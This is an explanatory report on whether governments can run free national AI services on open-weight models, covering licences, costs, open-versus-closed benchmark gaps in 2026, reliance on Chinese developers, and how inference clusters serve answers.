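# Free public access to open-weight AI models: whether governments can run the service, and whether model weights should be released

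## What open weights give a government, and what it must still supply

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download. Anyone with enough computing power can then run it without further help from the developer. A government could take a strong open-weight model, run it on publicly funded computers, and let every resident use it free. South Korea plans to open a free national service on 15 December 2026. The download costs almost nothing, but most of what residents would notice, including the speed of replies and the assistant's command of their language, depends on later work and spending.

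### Models, weights and answers

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists of a mathematical structure and a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, software runs enormous amounts of text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. This takes weeks or months on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations in parallel. After training, the weights stay the same unless someone changes them by fine-tuning, a round of further training that costs a small fraction as much as the original training.

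Inference means running the finished model to produce answers. The software splits the user's text into tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and computes the reply one token at a time, going through the weights again for each one. A 300-word answer is about 400 tokens. Each answer requires its own processor time and electricity.

*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes a model from a system. A model is the structure, the weights and the code that loads them. A system adds the parts that let people use the model, such as an interface. An open release gives a government the model, but the government must still supply those other parts before residents can use it.

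### Degrees of openness

With a closed model, a company keeps the weights on its own machines or its partners'. Customers use the model through a chat page or an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API. The company can still change the model, raise the price or close an account.

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up that control over anyone who holds a copy, though the licence may set conditions. Meta published its Llama models under its own licences. In *Public AI*, a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025) judge those licences too restrictive to count as open source. Many developers also withhold the training data. Without it, a government can still run, test and fine-tune a model, but cannot inspect what went into it or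 rebuild it from scratch.

The most open releases include the weights, training code, data and documentation, all under licences that permit free use and modification. Examples include OLMo, from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and Alia, from the publicly funded Barcelona Supercomputing Center. Many other releases provide more than the weights but less than this full set. Sieker and colleagues cite two frameworks for grading openness that list up to 16 components.

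Stinckwich and colleagues likewise treat openness as a matter of degree, and add that an open licence does not guarantee public benefit. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-backed body that certifies open software and data, adapted its standard to AI in 2025. In a foreword to the 2026 report, Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, writes that no AI system has yet been formally recognised under the standard, though the report itself mentions a very small number of tentative approvals.

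### Available and accessible

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calls a model available when its developer has released it, and accessible when people have the practical means to use it. Irene Solaiman, the lead author, heads global policy at Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts open-weight models. In *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (2025), a talk on the paper, Solaiman asked the audience who had used a language model through a text box and who had hosted one. Far fewer had hosted one, even at an event on AI safety.

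The paper sorts the means of access under three headings, the first of which is resources. The largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, needs at least eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Eight cost about $200,000 in early 2025, not including servers, electricity and maintenance. They can hold one compressed copy of the model, which could serve only a small share of a country's residents.

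Technical usability covers interfaces, APIs, documentation and the skill users need. ChatGPT runs on closed models but is extremely accessible because users only have to type. Running model weights downloaded from a website takes an engineer. Solaiman and colleagues point out that ease of use helps everyone, including people with bad intentions, such as the man who used ChatGPT to plan his attack before blowing up a Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel on 1 January 2025.

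Their last heading, utility, covers whether the model is useful to the people who can reach it. This depends most obviously on language. The documentation for Llama 3.1 lists eight supported languages, not including Korean, while that for DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model of the same period, lists dozens, including Korean. Utility also depends on whether a model handles images, how long a document it can take in, and when its training data end. An assistant whose data end in October 2023 will give wrong answers about any benefit rule that changed later, unless it has some connection to newer sources.

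Solaiman and colleagues compared these two open-weight models with two closed ones, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that much the same considerations applied to all four. For residents, an open-weight model that nobody operates is less accessible than a closed model with a free website. A government can fix the first shortage with money and the second with engineers. Utility is harder to fix. Fine-tuning can improve a model's Estonian, but it works best on a model that already has some ability in the language, so the initial choice of model matters.

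### Who pays for the answers

*Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) argues for public funding on the grounds that the resources needed to run large models are scarce. It contrasts these models with ordinary open-source software such as Linux, a free operating system that anyone can run on a personal computer and that costs the project almost nothing for each additional user. A large model needs GPUs for inference, software to spread requests across them, and somebody to pay for both as long as people keep using it. The paper therefore calls published weights "inert" for everyone who lacks capital, hardware and engineers.

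In economics, a public good is one that a person can use without leaving less for others, and from which nobody can practically be excluded. A file of openly released weights comes close to this, but the model's answers do not, because a cluster of GPUs can produce only so many tokens a second and users compete for them. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) compares inference with electricity and draws the same distinction between information, which is not depleted by use, and energy and computing capacity, which are limited. Tan and colleagues describe large models as "impure public goods" and compare them to a library where the books are free but the catalogue is so vast that readers must hire a guide to find anything.

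An ordinary personal computer can run a model with eight billion weights, so "inert" is too strong a word for small models. Tan and colleagues acknowledge the progress in this direction, but reply that such models come without the search tools, continual updates and service guarantees of a hosted assistant.

A more serious objection is that commercial hosts already run open-weight models cheaply. In early 2025 DeepSeek charged $1.10 per million tokens of output from its V3 model, so a 400-token reply cost less than a twentieth of a US cent, excluding the smaller charge for the question. At that price, the cost of one answer is hardly a barrier for an individual. The total becomes significant for a government budget when millions of people ask many questions a day, or when they use agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and consume far more tokens than a chat reply.

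Tan and colleagues answer that commercial offers can disappear. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, ended the free tier of its Qwen Code service in April 2026, and the press reported that month that Meta was moving from Llama to closed models. These cases show that a company can end a free service or stop publishing new models, but not that it can withdraw weights others have already downloaded. A government that has stored the weights can keep running the same version, subject to the licence, and Llama's licence includes terms on revocation. The government must still budget for inference each year and find a replacement when the model becomes outdated.

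Tan and colleagues do not estimate how many people the cost of inference shuts out. The usage figures in their paper are download counts, which they cite to show that well-funded companies trained most of the widely used open models. In late January 2026, Llama 3.1-8B had about 6 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 900,000 for Pythia and 170,000 for OLMo 3-7B, both from non-profits. But CLAP, an audio model from the non-profit LAION, had 14 million, and LAION had trained its models on public supercomputers. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one download may serve a whole company and one company may download the same file many times. Still, LAION's example suggests that governments' supercomputers can be used to train models that many people want.

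An operator must pay for more than GPUs. Tan and colleagues note that many open releases are research products, without the testing and monitoring that a public service requires. The software also needs maintenance. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) traces the finances of llama.cpp, a widely used free program for running models on local machines, whose early investment did not fund full-time maintenance indefinitely. The paper recommends public grants for such tools, modelled on an existing US National Science Foundation programme for open-source infrastructure.

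Tan and colleagues concede that Meta and other companies that publish weights would benefit if the public paid for inference, because cheaper inference makes the applications built on it more valuable. They propose that governments attach public-interest conditions to the money they already spend on AI, and do not insist on new spending.

### What "public AI" means

Tan and colleagues call their remedy public AI, a term in use since 2023. Advocates of public AI agree that AI should have public funding and oversight, but they disagree about how much the state has to own.

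The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition whose white paper is hosted by the American advocacy group Public Knowledge, sets three requirements for public AI. Everyone should have access to essential AI tools free or at cost, the public should have ultimate control over their development, and funding should be durable enough to keep them public permanently. The network favours a public option that would operate alongside commercial services and set a floor for price and quality. A free national assistant fits this description well.

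In the Bertelsmann paper, Sieker and colleagues define public AI by open access to components, a public purpose and public control, which may consist of oversight or funding without ownership. They grade projects on six levels. The lowest covers commercial components that anyone may use, such as PyTorch, a programming library that Meta released. The highest covers projects like Alia, which has public data, a public model and a public supercomputer. A national service that ran a Chinese or American open-weight model on a state cluster would fit this scale imperfectly, scoring high for its computers and low for its model. The paper also says that public policy should aim to reduce dependence on commercial systems rather than build competitors to them, and one of its main recommendations is public computing power for open-source developers. *European Public AI Policy Brief*, a later publication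 by Tarkowski and Sieker, again asks for public computing capacity to support open-source development.

*Policy 101*, by Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir at Harvard's Ash Center, adopts the definition of public AI that gives the state the largest role, taken from a Vanderbilt University paper. It combines publicly owned and operated computing, data and models with utility-style regulation of private AI companies. *Policy 101* also urges governments to recruit technical staff, without whom a state could own a computing cluster and still depend on contractors to run it.

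### Four ways to provide the service

A government can provide public access to AI models in four ways, which differ in who owns the processors and who operates the service. Only some of them depend on open weights.

| Form of provision | Who owns the GPUs | Who runs the model | Does it depend on open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned cluster | A public body | A public body or its contractor | Yes, unless a developer supplies a private copy |
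| Rented GPUs | A cloud company | A public body or its contractor | Yes, with the same exception |
| Subsidised private operators | The operators or their suppliers | The operators | Only if the state makes it a condition |
| Bought subscriptions | The developer or its suppliers | The developer | No |

A state-owned cluster requires a large upfront payment but gives the most control. The operator chooses the model version, keeps residents' conversations on its own machines and can fine-tune the model. Renting replaces the upfront payment with hourly charges but leaves the state dependent on the cloud company for capacity. With subsidies or subscriptions, the state can begin sooner and needs fewer engineers, but it can influence the service only through the contract.

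The table also shows why two questions need separate answers. The first is whether a state can and should give its residents access to AI. The answer depends on cost, competence and the dangers of a state-run assistant, and a government that answers yes could still buy subscriptions to a closed model. The second is whether developers should publish the weights of strong models. Publication lets any government, company or criminal group with the necessary hardware run them. A state that wants to run a strong model itself needs only one copy, which a developer could supply under contract, so a good case for public access does not settle whether weights should be published.

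## How strong the available open models are, and who supplies them

At the start of December 2026, the strongest model a government could download was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It is close to the best closed models in everyday conversation but far behind them on long tasks that a model carries out alone. Most of the open models nearest to it in strength are also Chinese, so a government that relies on open weights depends on a few companies it has no influence over.

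### What an operator can download

Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own website and API in late October and published the weights on 4 November. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, about seven times as many as the largest Llama 3.1. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only part of it, about 104 billion weights. The computing needed for a reply depends mainly on that smaller number, but the machines must hold all 2.8 trillion weights in memory. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the size of the files as about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after compression to four bits per weight. K3.1 Pro accepts text and images and can take in a million tokens at once, roughly 1,500 pages.

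The other leading Chinese releases are Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, had 744 billion weights, 40 billion of them active for each token, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). In July, Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion weights, and the investor Tunguz (2026) listed it among the open releases expected that summer. On 1 December, Amazon published Ergo, its first open-weight model, which has 1.1 trillion weights, 55 billion of them active. TrustList's *Ergo launch*, a page in a software directory, lists download sizes from 626 gigabytes to 2.22 terabytes, depending on the precision. Ergo reads and writes only text, so residents could not show it a photograph of a letter or form.

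Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, combines nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score out of 100. When it introduced version 5 of this index on 27 October, the closed models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led with 58 and 57. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 46, but Moonshot had not yet published its weights. The best models that anyone could download that day, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, both scored 32, below the 36 scored by Claude Haiku 5.5, a small closed model. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights a week later, which cut the gap between the best downloadable model and Claude Opus 5.5 from 26 points to 12.

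Open models come with different licences, some of which restrict use. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, published its 975-billion-weight model Inkling in July under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the files. Amazon wrote its own licence for Ergo. In its dataset of models, the research organisation Epoch AI classes GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6, predecessors of the current Chinese leaders, as free of restrictions on use, but classes Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot published in November 2025, as restricted. A government's lawyers need to read the licence of the exact version that the engineers intend to run, because terms can change between versions.

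### Measuring the gap in months and in points

Analysts measure the distance between open and closed models in two ways. The gap in points is the best closed model's score on a given day minus the best open model's. The lag in months is the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which places models from different years on one scale. On 3 December, Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, while the best open model, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, had 337. An earlier closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days before, so the open models were about three months behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, and it grew by a day each day over the next 29 days because nobody released a better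 open model.

Closed models improve in jumps, so an open model's gap in points cannot be calculated from its lag in months. The lag is counted from the date a closed model first reached the open model's level, and a jump widens the gap in points without changing that date. When Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, it trailed GPT-5.4 Pro by 6.1 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combination of many benchmarks. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points while the lag grew by only three days. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a similar case from June, when GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months old but trailed the newest one, Claude Fable 5, by nine points.

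The gap in points also depends on the tests. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the model a score of 55 on the previous version of the Intelligence Index, nine more than on version 5. It trailed the leader by 3 points on the old version and 12 on the new one. Version 5 dropped three evaluations and added harder ones, including a set of scientific research tasks on which K3.1 Pro scored 34% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59%. On HLE-Diamond, a set of very difficult academic questions, they scored 37% and 68%. If the index is a plain weighted average, these two tests account for about 7 of the 12 points. A government that wants an assistant for tax forms and school homework could reasonably give these two tests less weight than the index does.

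It is hard to tell whether open models are catching up. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months and the average gap at 8 points for January to May 2026, up from the three months and 7 points it had measured earlier. The error margins are wide enough that an average over several months is more informative than any single comparison. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6, for example, is 148 to 159 points, which is wider than the average gap. Raschka's figures for individual releases also show no clear trend: Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at launch in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in 2025, Kimi K3 95 days in July 2026 and Ergo 175 days in December.

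Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), writing for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, are more optimistic in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use different benchmarks for each, because developers create each benchmark to separate the models of its time and then train their models until everyone scores well. In every era, a leading laboratory makes an advance and pulls ahead. Competitors then work out what it did, partly through distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one). By their measure, open models have taken half as long in each new era as in the previous one to match the closed model that began it.

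That trend rests on only three eras, and Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the benchmarks partly by taste. They also measure how long open models take to reach a fixed target, whereas Epoch AI and Raschka compare open models with a moving frontier. Open developers could copy each breakthrough faster than the last and still stay three or four months behind, as long as the closed laboratories also sped up. The measured lag also depends on which index is used. The forum post *how far do open weights trail the frontier* redraws a chart of the lag with Epoch AI's index in place of Artificial Analysis's, and the apparent collapse of the lag in the most recent months disappears.

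All these figures compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, but only released models matter to residents choosing between a state service and a commercial one.

### Where residents would notice the difference

The website Arena shows people two anonymous answers to their own question and asks which is better. It turns the votes into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led for 16 to 22 November with 1527, while Kimi K3 had 1488 and K3.1 Pro had 1482. Under the Elo formula, Gemini's 39-point lead over Kimi K3 means that people prefer its answer about 56% of the time. Many residents would not notice the difference in a week of ordinary questions.

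However, Arena measures which answer people prefer, and they may prefer a wrong answer about housing benefit because it reads well. Arena therefore does not replace a test of accuracy on a country's own rules.

The gap is much wider when a model has to work alone for a long time. When Amazon released Ergo's weights, it published a comparison of Ergo with other open and closed models (Amazon, 2026). The table gives four tests from that comparison, all of which Amazon ran itself. GDPval-AA covers professional tasks such as writing reports, DeepSWE is a public set of programming tasks, and the last two columns show private tests whose data Amazon says it kept out of training.

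| Model | Developer | Professional tasks (GDPval-AA) | Public coding tasks (DeepSWE) | Amazon's private coding tasks | Amazon's very long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 89.0 | 77.9 | 58.6 | 13.1 |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | 86.2 | 74.2 | 65.4 | 20.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 87.4 | 69.5 | 44.3 | 9.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab, US | 88.4 | 67.3 | 51.3 | 6.0 |
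| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 86.7 | 59.1 | 39.4 | 7.5 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | 86.3 | 56.6 | 28.1 | 1.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | Anthropic, US | 84.4 | 75.2 | 78.7 | 72.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Anthropic, US | 90.8 | 71.3 | 85.3 | 60.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | OpenAI, US | 87.5 | 71.2 | 80.8 | 44.9 |

On the professional tasks, all nine models score within seven points of each other, and Fable 5.2, the strongest model overall on Raschka's figures, scores lowest. Open models may be as good as closed ones at this kind of work, or the test may have become too easy to separate strong models. Artificial Analysis removed a later version of the test from its index in October. On the very long tasks, the best open model scores less than half as much as the weakest of the three closed models.

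In the coding columns, K3.1 Pro beats Opus 5.5 by almost 7 points on the public tasks but trails it by 27 on the private ones, which suggests caution about public benchmarks. Developers can train towards a public test, even without meaning to. Amazon drew the private tasks from its own businesses, and its own model scores highest on them among the open models, which is a reason to give less weight to the ranking of the open models. But Artificial Analysis found a similar gap between open and closed models on another company's private coding test, where Opus 5.5 scored 46% and the best open model 28%.

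K3.1 Pro looks better on evidence from actual use. Arena also ranks agents on real sessions, using whether users confirm that a task is finished, whether they praise or complain, and how often commands fail. 问舟 reports that K3.1 Pro came 13th overall and first among open models, based on more than 17,500 sessions. EconoTimes' *Amazon's Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) puts Ergo 32nd overall and fourth among open models. The tasks people give agents are probably shorter on average than Amazon's hardest tasks.

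Open models lag further behind on images than on text. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that they were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Someone who photographs a leaking boiler and asks what to do would probably notice the difference sooner than someone who asks for help with a letter.

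General rankings are little help in choosing a model for smaller languages. None of the nine evaluations in the Intelligence Index tests Estonian or Welsh, so a model's rank does not show how well it writes either language. A government has to run its own comparison before it chooses a model, using native speakers and real questions from residents. The best choice could be a model that ranks far down the international lists.

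### Dependence on a few Chinese developers

The three highest-scoring open-weight models in Artificial Analysis's 27 October announcement all came from Chinese companies. A government could keep using the copies it had already downloaded, but it would need someone to publish newer models.

These companies publish weights when it suits their business, and some already hold back their best models. Epoch AI's dataset lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API, although Alibaba has published many other Qwen models. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for about eleven days before releasing the weights as promised. If it had not released them, the best open models for most of November would have been the two that scored 32.

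American export policy also threatens the supply. Chinese laboratories have used advanced Nvidia chips without importing them by renting them in data centres outside China. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026) that a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Business Times article, say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad.

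That forecast is anonymous and describes the worst case, but longer gaps between releases would leave open models further behind. If a new open model is three months behind the closed frontier when it is released, it will be nine months behind after six months and fifteen months behind after a year. Smaller updates between releases would reduce this lag. Kimi's announcement describes K3.1 Pro as the July model K3 with much more post-training, in which developers train a finished base model on particular tasks and reward good results. But post-training also needs chips, and Moonshot used substantially more computing power to post-train K3.1 Pro than K3.

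The rule affects how Chinese companies obtain computing power. It does not stop a government in Seoul or Lisbon from running Kimi weights on its own machines. Other measures, including China's draft export controls and proposed American bans, could affect that more directly. If Cloutier and colleagues are right about how Chinese developers catch up, a crackdown on distillation would also slow those developers.

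### American, European and Korean alternatives

Ergo makes an American alternative much more credible than it was in October. By Raschka's measure, it was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December and K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, so a government that ruled out Chinese models would give up about three months. It would also give up image input, unless it ran a second model beside Ergo. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch as saying that Amazon optimised the model for its own chips and that it is unclear how easily others can run it at first. Amazon says that vLLM and SGLang, the most popular programs for running open-weight models, support it.

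Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small is only four points behind Ergo on the agent ranking that EconoTimes reports, and ahead of it in general chat. It could therefore be the better choice for a service that mostly answers questions. In April the press reported that Meta was moving towards closed models. Meta has since published Muse Spark Open, but it trails both Ergo and Inkling 2 Small in Amazon's coding tests. Meta's change of course also shows that American developers are no more obliged than Chinese ones to keep publishing open models. Amazon does have a commercial reason to publish, since it sells the computing power on which many customers will run its model.

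The strongest European model in Amazon's comparison is Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral. It scored 39.4 on the private coding tasks, almost matching the 40.8 scored by Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model of the previous generation. On the professional tasks it was within a point of GPT-6 Astra. It is therefore a plausible basis for an assistant that drafts letters and explains documents, but a weak one for agents. Publicly funded European projects, such as Switzerland's Apertus, prioritize openness about training data over matching the most capable models.

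SK Telecom's A.X K1 has about 500 billion weights and LG AI Research's K-EXAONE has 236 billion, so the range of 7 to 32 billion that some commentary gives for Korean models is true of only some of them. A.X K1 is still less than half the size of Ergo and less than a fifth the size of K3.1 Pro. But size is a poor guide to quality. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 11 points higher than GLM-5.1 on an earlier version of the Intelligence Index, although it was no larger.

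Amazon's comparison includes no Korean model, so it does not measure how far Korean models trail. Their obvious advantage is that they were built for Korean users, and the narrow spread of the Arena ratings suggests that a model can be well below the frontier and still satisfy people who want a conversation. A national model that handles Korean honorifics and official vocabulary well might serve residents better than K3.1 Pro for most daily questions. This reasoning does not extend to long agent tasks, where even the far larger models from Amazon and Moonshot are a long way behind the frontier.

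### What a state keeps if releases stop

If every developer stopped releasing model weights tomorrow, a government could keep running its copy of K3.1 Pro and connect it to a search engine so that its answers included new laws and prices. But the model's lag behind the best closed models would grow by a day each day, reaching about fifteen months by December 2027.

How much residents would lose by using an older model depends on what they use it for. In conversation, models fall behind slowly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and in the November Arena ratings it still had 1503 points, the same as the new Fable 5.2. Kimi K3, released in July, was rated slightly higher than its successor. Models fall behind much faster when they work as agents. On Amazon's very long tasks, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, scored 7.3, a tenth of Fable 5.2's score.

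A state could also try to improve the last published model. K3.1 Pro is evidence that further training of an existing model can bring large gains. On Arena's agent ranking, K3 did 0.9% better than the average model, and K3.1 Pro did 5.1% better. But Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro on hundreds of kinds of task at once, with software it had built for the purpose and a team that already knew the model. Few governments employ such a team, and several might have to share one.

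## How a cluster turns model weights into answers

To offer a downloaded model to the public, a government needs a cluster, which is a group of linked servers containing GPUs. The number of residents a cluster can serve depends on its processors and memory, how quickly each reply must appear, how long the conversations are, and how well the operator configures the software.

### The path of one question

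Suppose a resident asks whether a part-time job would affect their housing benefit. The service checks that they are signed in and within any daily limit, and a router then picks a group of GPUs that holds a copy of the model and has room for another conversation. If the resident is continuing an earlier conversation, a good router picks the group that still has it in memory, because that group can avoid reprocessing most of it.

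The software then assembles the prompt, which is everything the model receives. It contains the question, the operator's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and any search results, so a 20-token question can become a prompt of several thousand tokens. Many services also run a small model that screens the prompt for prohibited requests.

The GPUs process the prompt in a step called prefill and produce the reply in a step called decode. During decode, each new token becomes part of the input for the next one. The server sends tokens to the phone as they appear. A second filter checks the reply either all at once, which delays it, or in pieces, which may force the service to withdraw text the resident has already seen. The system also logs token counts, response times and errors. Capacity planning needs only these numbers, so keeping the text of conversations is a separate policy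 decision.

### Why prefill and decode have different limits

A GPU keeps the weights in its memory and has to move them to its arithmetic units to use them. During prefill, it already has the whole prompt, so it can fetch a weight once and apply it to thousands of tokens. Arithmetic speed then limits how fast it runs. During decode, it cannot start on a token until it has the previous one. With only one conversation running, it fetches every weight it needs to produce just one token, and the arithmetic units are idle most of the time, waiting for data from memory.

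A GPU can do arithmetic much faster than it can read weights from memory. *Should You Split Decode?* (2026) lists the Vera Rubin, the newest GPU discussed here, at 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations and 19.2 terabytes of memory traffic per second. It can therefore perform about 910 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. An 8-bit weight is one byte, and each token needs two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. To keep its arithmetic units busy, the GPU has to apply each weight it fetches to about 450 tokens. It can do this when processing a long prompt, but not when generating a single reply, because it produces the reply one token at a time.

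Memory speed also limits how fast one person can receive a reply. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, which accompany its open inference benchmark, use GLM-5 as an example. At 4 bits, the model needs about 21 gigabytes of weights for each token. Eight B200 GPUs can fetch 64 terabytes per second, enough for about 3,000 tokens per second. The fastest result with conventional software, on a newer system, was 181 tokens per second for a prompt of 8,000 tokens. Most of the shortfall comes from small delays in starting and synchronising the many programs that run for each token. Specialised software called TileRT reached 340 tokens per second on eight B200s, but they could serve only one request at a time.

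### How much memory a model needs

The memory that a running model needs is roughly:

(number of weights × bytes per weight) + (conversations × tokens per conversation × bytes per token)

For a model of one trillion weights, the first term is 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits (one byte) per weight and 500 gigabytes at 4 bits. Real 4-bit files are a few per cent larger because they also contain scaling factors. The table uses the memory sizes in NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* to show how many GPUs are needed to hold the weights alone.

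| GPU | Memory per GPU | Fewest GPUs at 8 bits | Fewest GPUs at 4 bits | Memory left over in a group of eight at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 13 | 7 | 140 GB |
| B200 | 180 GB | 6 | 3 | 940 GB |
| B300 | 270 GB | 4 | 2 | 1,660 GB |
| GB300 or Vera Rubin | 288 GB | 4 | 2 | 1,804 GB |

Using the fewest GPUs that can hold a model is rarely sensible, because every conversation also needs working memory. Two B300s could hold the 4-bit model with only 40 gigabytes to spare. For each token in the conversation so far, the model stores intermediate results, called the KV cache, so that it does not have to reprocess the whole conversation to produce the next token.

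The size of the KV cache depends on the model's design. In Kimi K3, three of every four layers store a fixed-size summary, and only the fourth stores an entry for every token. SemiAnalysis found that K3 does not fit on a server with eight B200s but does fit on one with eight B300s, which leaves room for 3.25 million tokens in the KV cache. Eight B300s have 2,160 gigabytes of memory and K3's weights take about 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits, so each token takes at most 0.23 megabytes.

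A one-trillion-weight model that used working memory at the same rate would need about 1.2 gigabytes for a conversation of 5,000 tokens. Eight B200s could then hold about 800 such conversations at once. Agents need far more memory. In the coding sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded, the median request had 142,000 tokens of input, which would need 33 gigabytes, so the same eight GPUs could hold only 28 such requests at once.

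When GPU memory fills, the software can move old conversations to the server's ordinary memory or disk, or delete them and repeat the prefill when the user returns. On eight B300s, K3's throughput stopped rising when more than eight coding sessions ran at once. The system then reused less than 10% of earlier input, although about 95% was reusable.

DeepSeek's R1 model, from 2025, shows how much a shortage of memory can reduce the number of tokens a GPU processes. An 8-bit copy of its 671 billion weights does not fit on eight H100s, but it fits easily on eight H200s, which are essentially H100s with more and faster memory. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports 74 input and output tokens per second per GPU when each user receives 50 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982 in the same test. The two results used different serving software, which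 may explain part of the thirteenfold difference.

### Getting more answers from each GPU

Batching addresses the imbalance in decode. If 100 residents are waiting for their next token, the GPUs can fetch the weights once and calculate all 100 tokens together. Conversations can join or leave the batch at every step, so nobody waits for someone else's long reply to finish. But each conversation needs its own KV cache, and a few very long conversations can take as much memory as hundreds of short ones.

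Mixture-of-experts models do less arithmetic per token because each layer sends a token to only a few of its many blocks of weights, called experts. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, uses about 4% of its weights for any one token. But the tokens in a large batch go to different experts, so the GPUs still fetch nearly all the weights at each step, and each expert receives only a small share of the tokens. The batch would need about 12,000 tokens to give every expert 450.

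Operators therefore spread the experts over dozens of GPUs and pool the conversations from all of them. DeepSeek did this across many servers. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* describes the larger batches as the main gain. The method needs very fast links between GPUs. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a paper on an American open-weight model, the racks of 72 linked GPUs now on sale suit this method well because the experts can span the whole rack. The software can also copy the busiest experts to several GPUs so they don't delay the rest.

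Weights stored at 4 bits take half the space of 8-bit weights and half the time to fetch. The lower precision could also make answers worse. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 commercial services with the company's own runs of the same six open models. All three services that ran GLM-5.3 Flash at 4 bits matched the 8-bit reference. Like the general rankings, these tests did not cover smaller languages.

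Many prompts begin with the same text, and the software can keep the KV cache for that text and reuse it. A national assistant might put the same 2,000 tokens of instructions before every question. Reuse works only up to the first difference, so the shared instructions should come first and the resident's name and the date after them. Reuse saves the most computation for agents, which resend a growing history at every step. NVIDIA (2026) reports that the median length in one set of agent sessions grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th.

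An operator can also run prefill and decode on separate GPUs, so that a long new prompt does not interrupt replies already in progress. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compared 11 Vera Rubin GPUs that each did both jobs with 11 that were split, seven for prefill and four for decode. The split setup produced 10.3% more output per GPU, and the median user received tokens 61% faster. The KV cache has to move from the prefill GPUs to the decode GPUs, but *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) puts the transfer over fast links at about 1% of computing time. For an operator with a small team, a 10% gain may not justify the extra complexity at first.

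The Nemotron model also drafts five tokens ahead at each step. The full model checks the drafts together and keeps those that match its own choices, which uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. This helps most when the batch is small, because a large batch leaves fewer of those units idle.

### Speed for each user against total output

A larger batch produces more tokens in total, but each step takes longer, so each user's reply arrives more slowly. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis measured, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's total output by about 97%, from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200.

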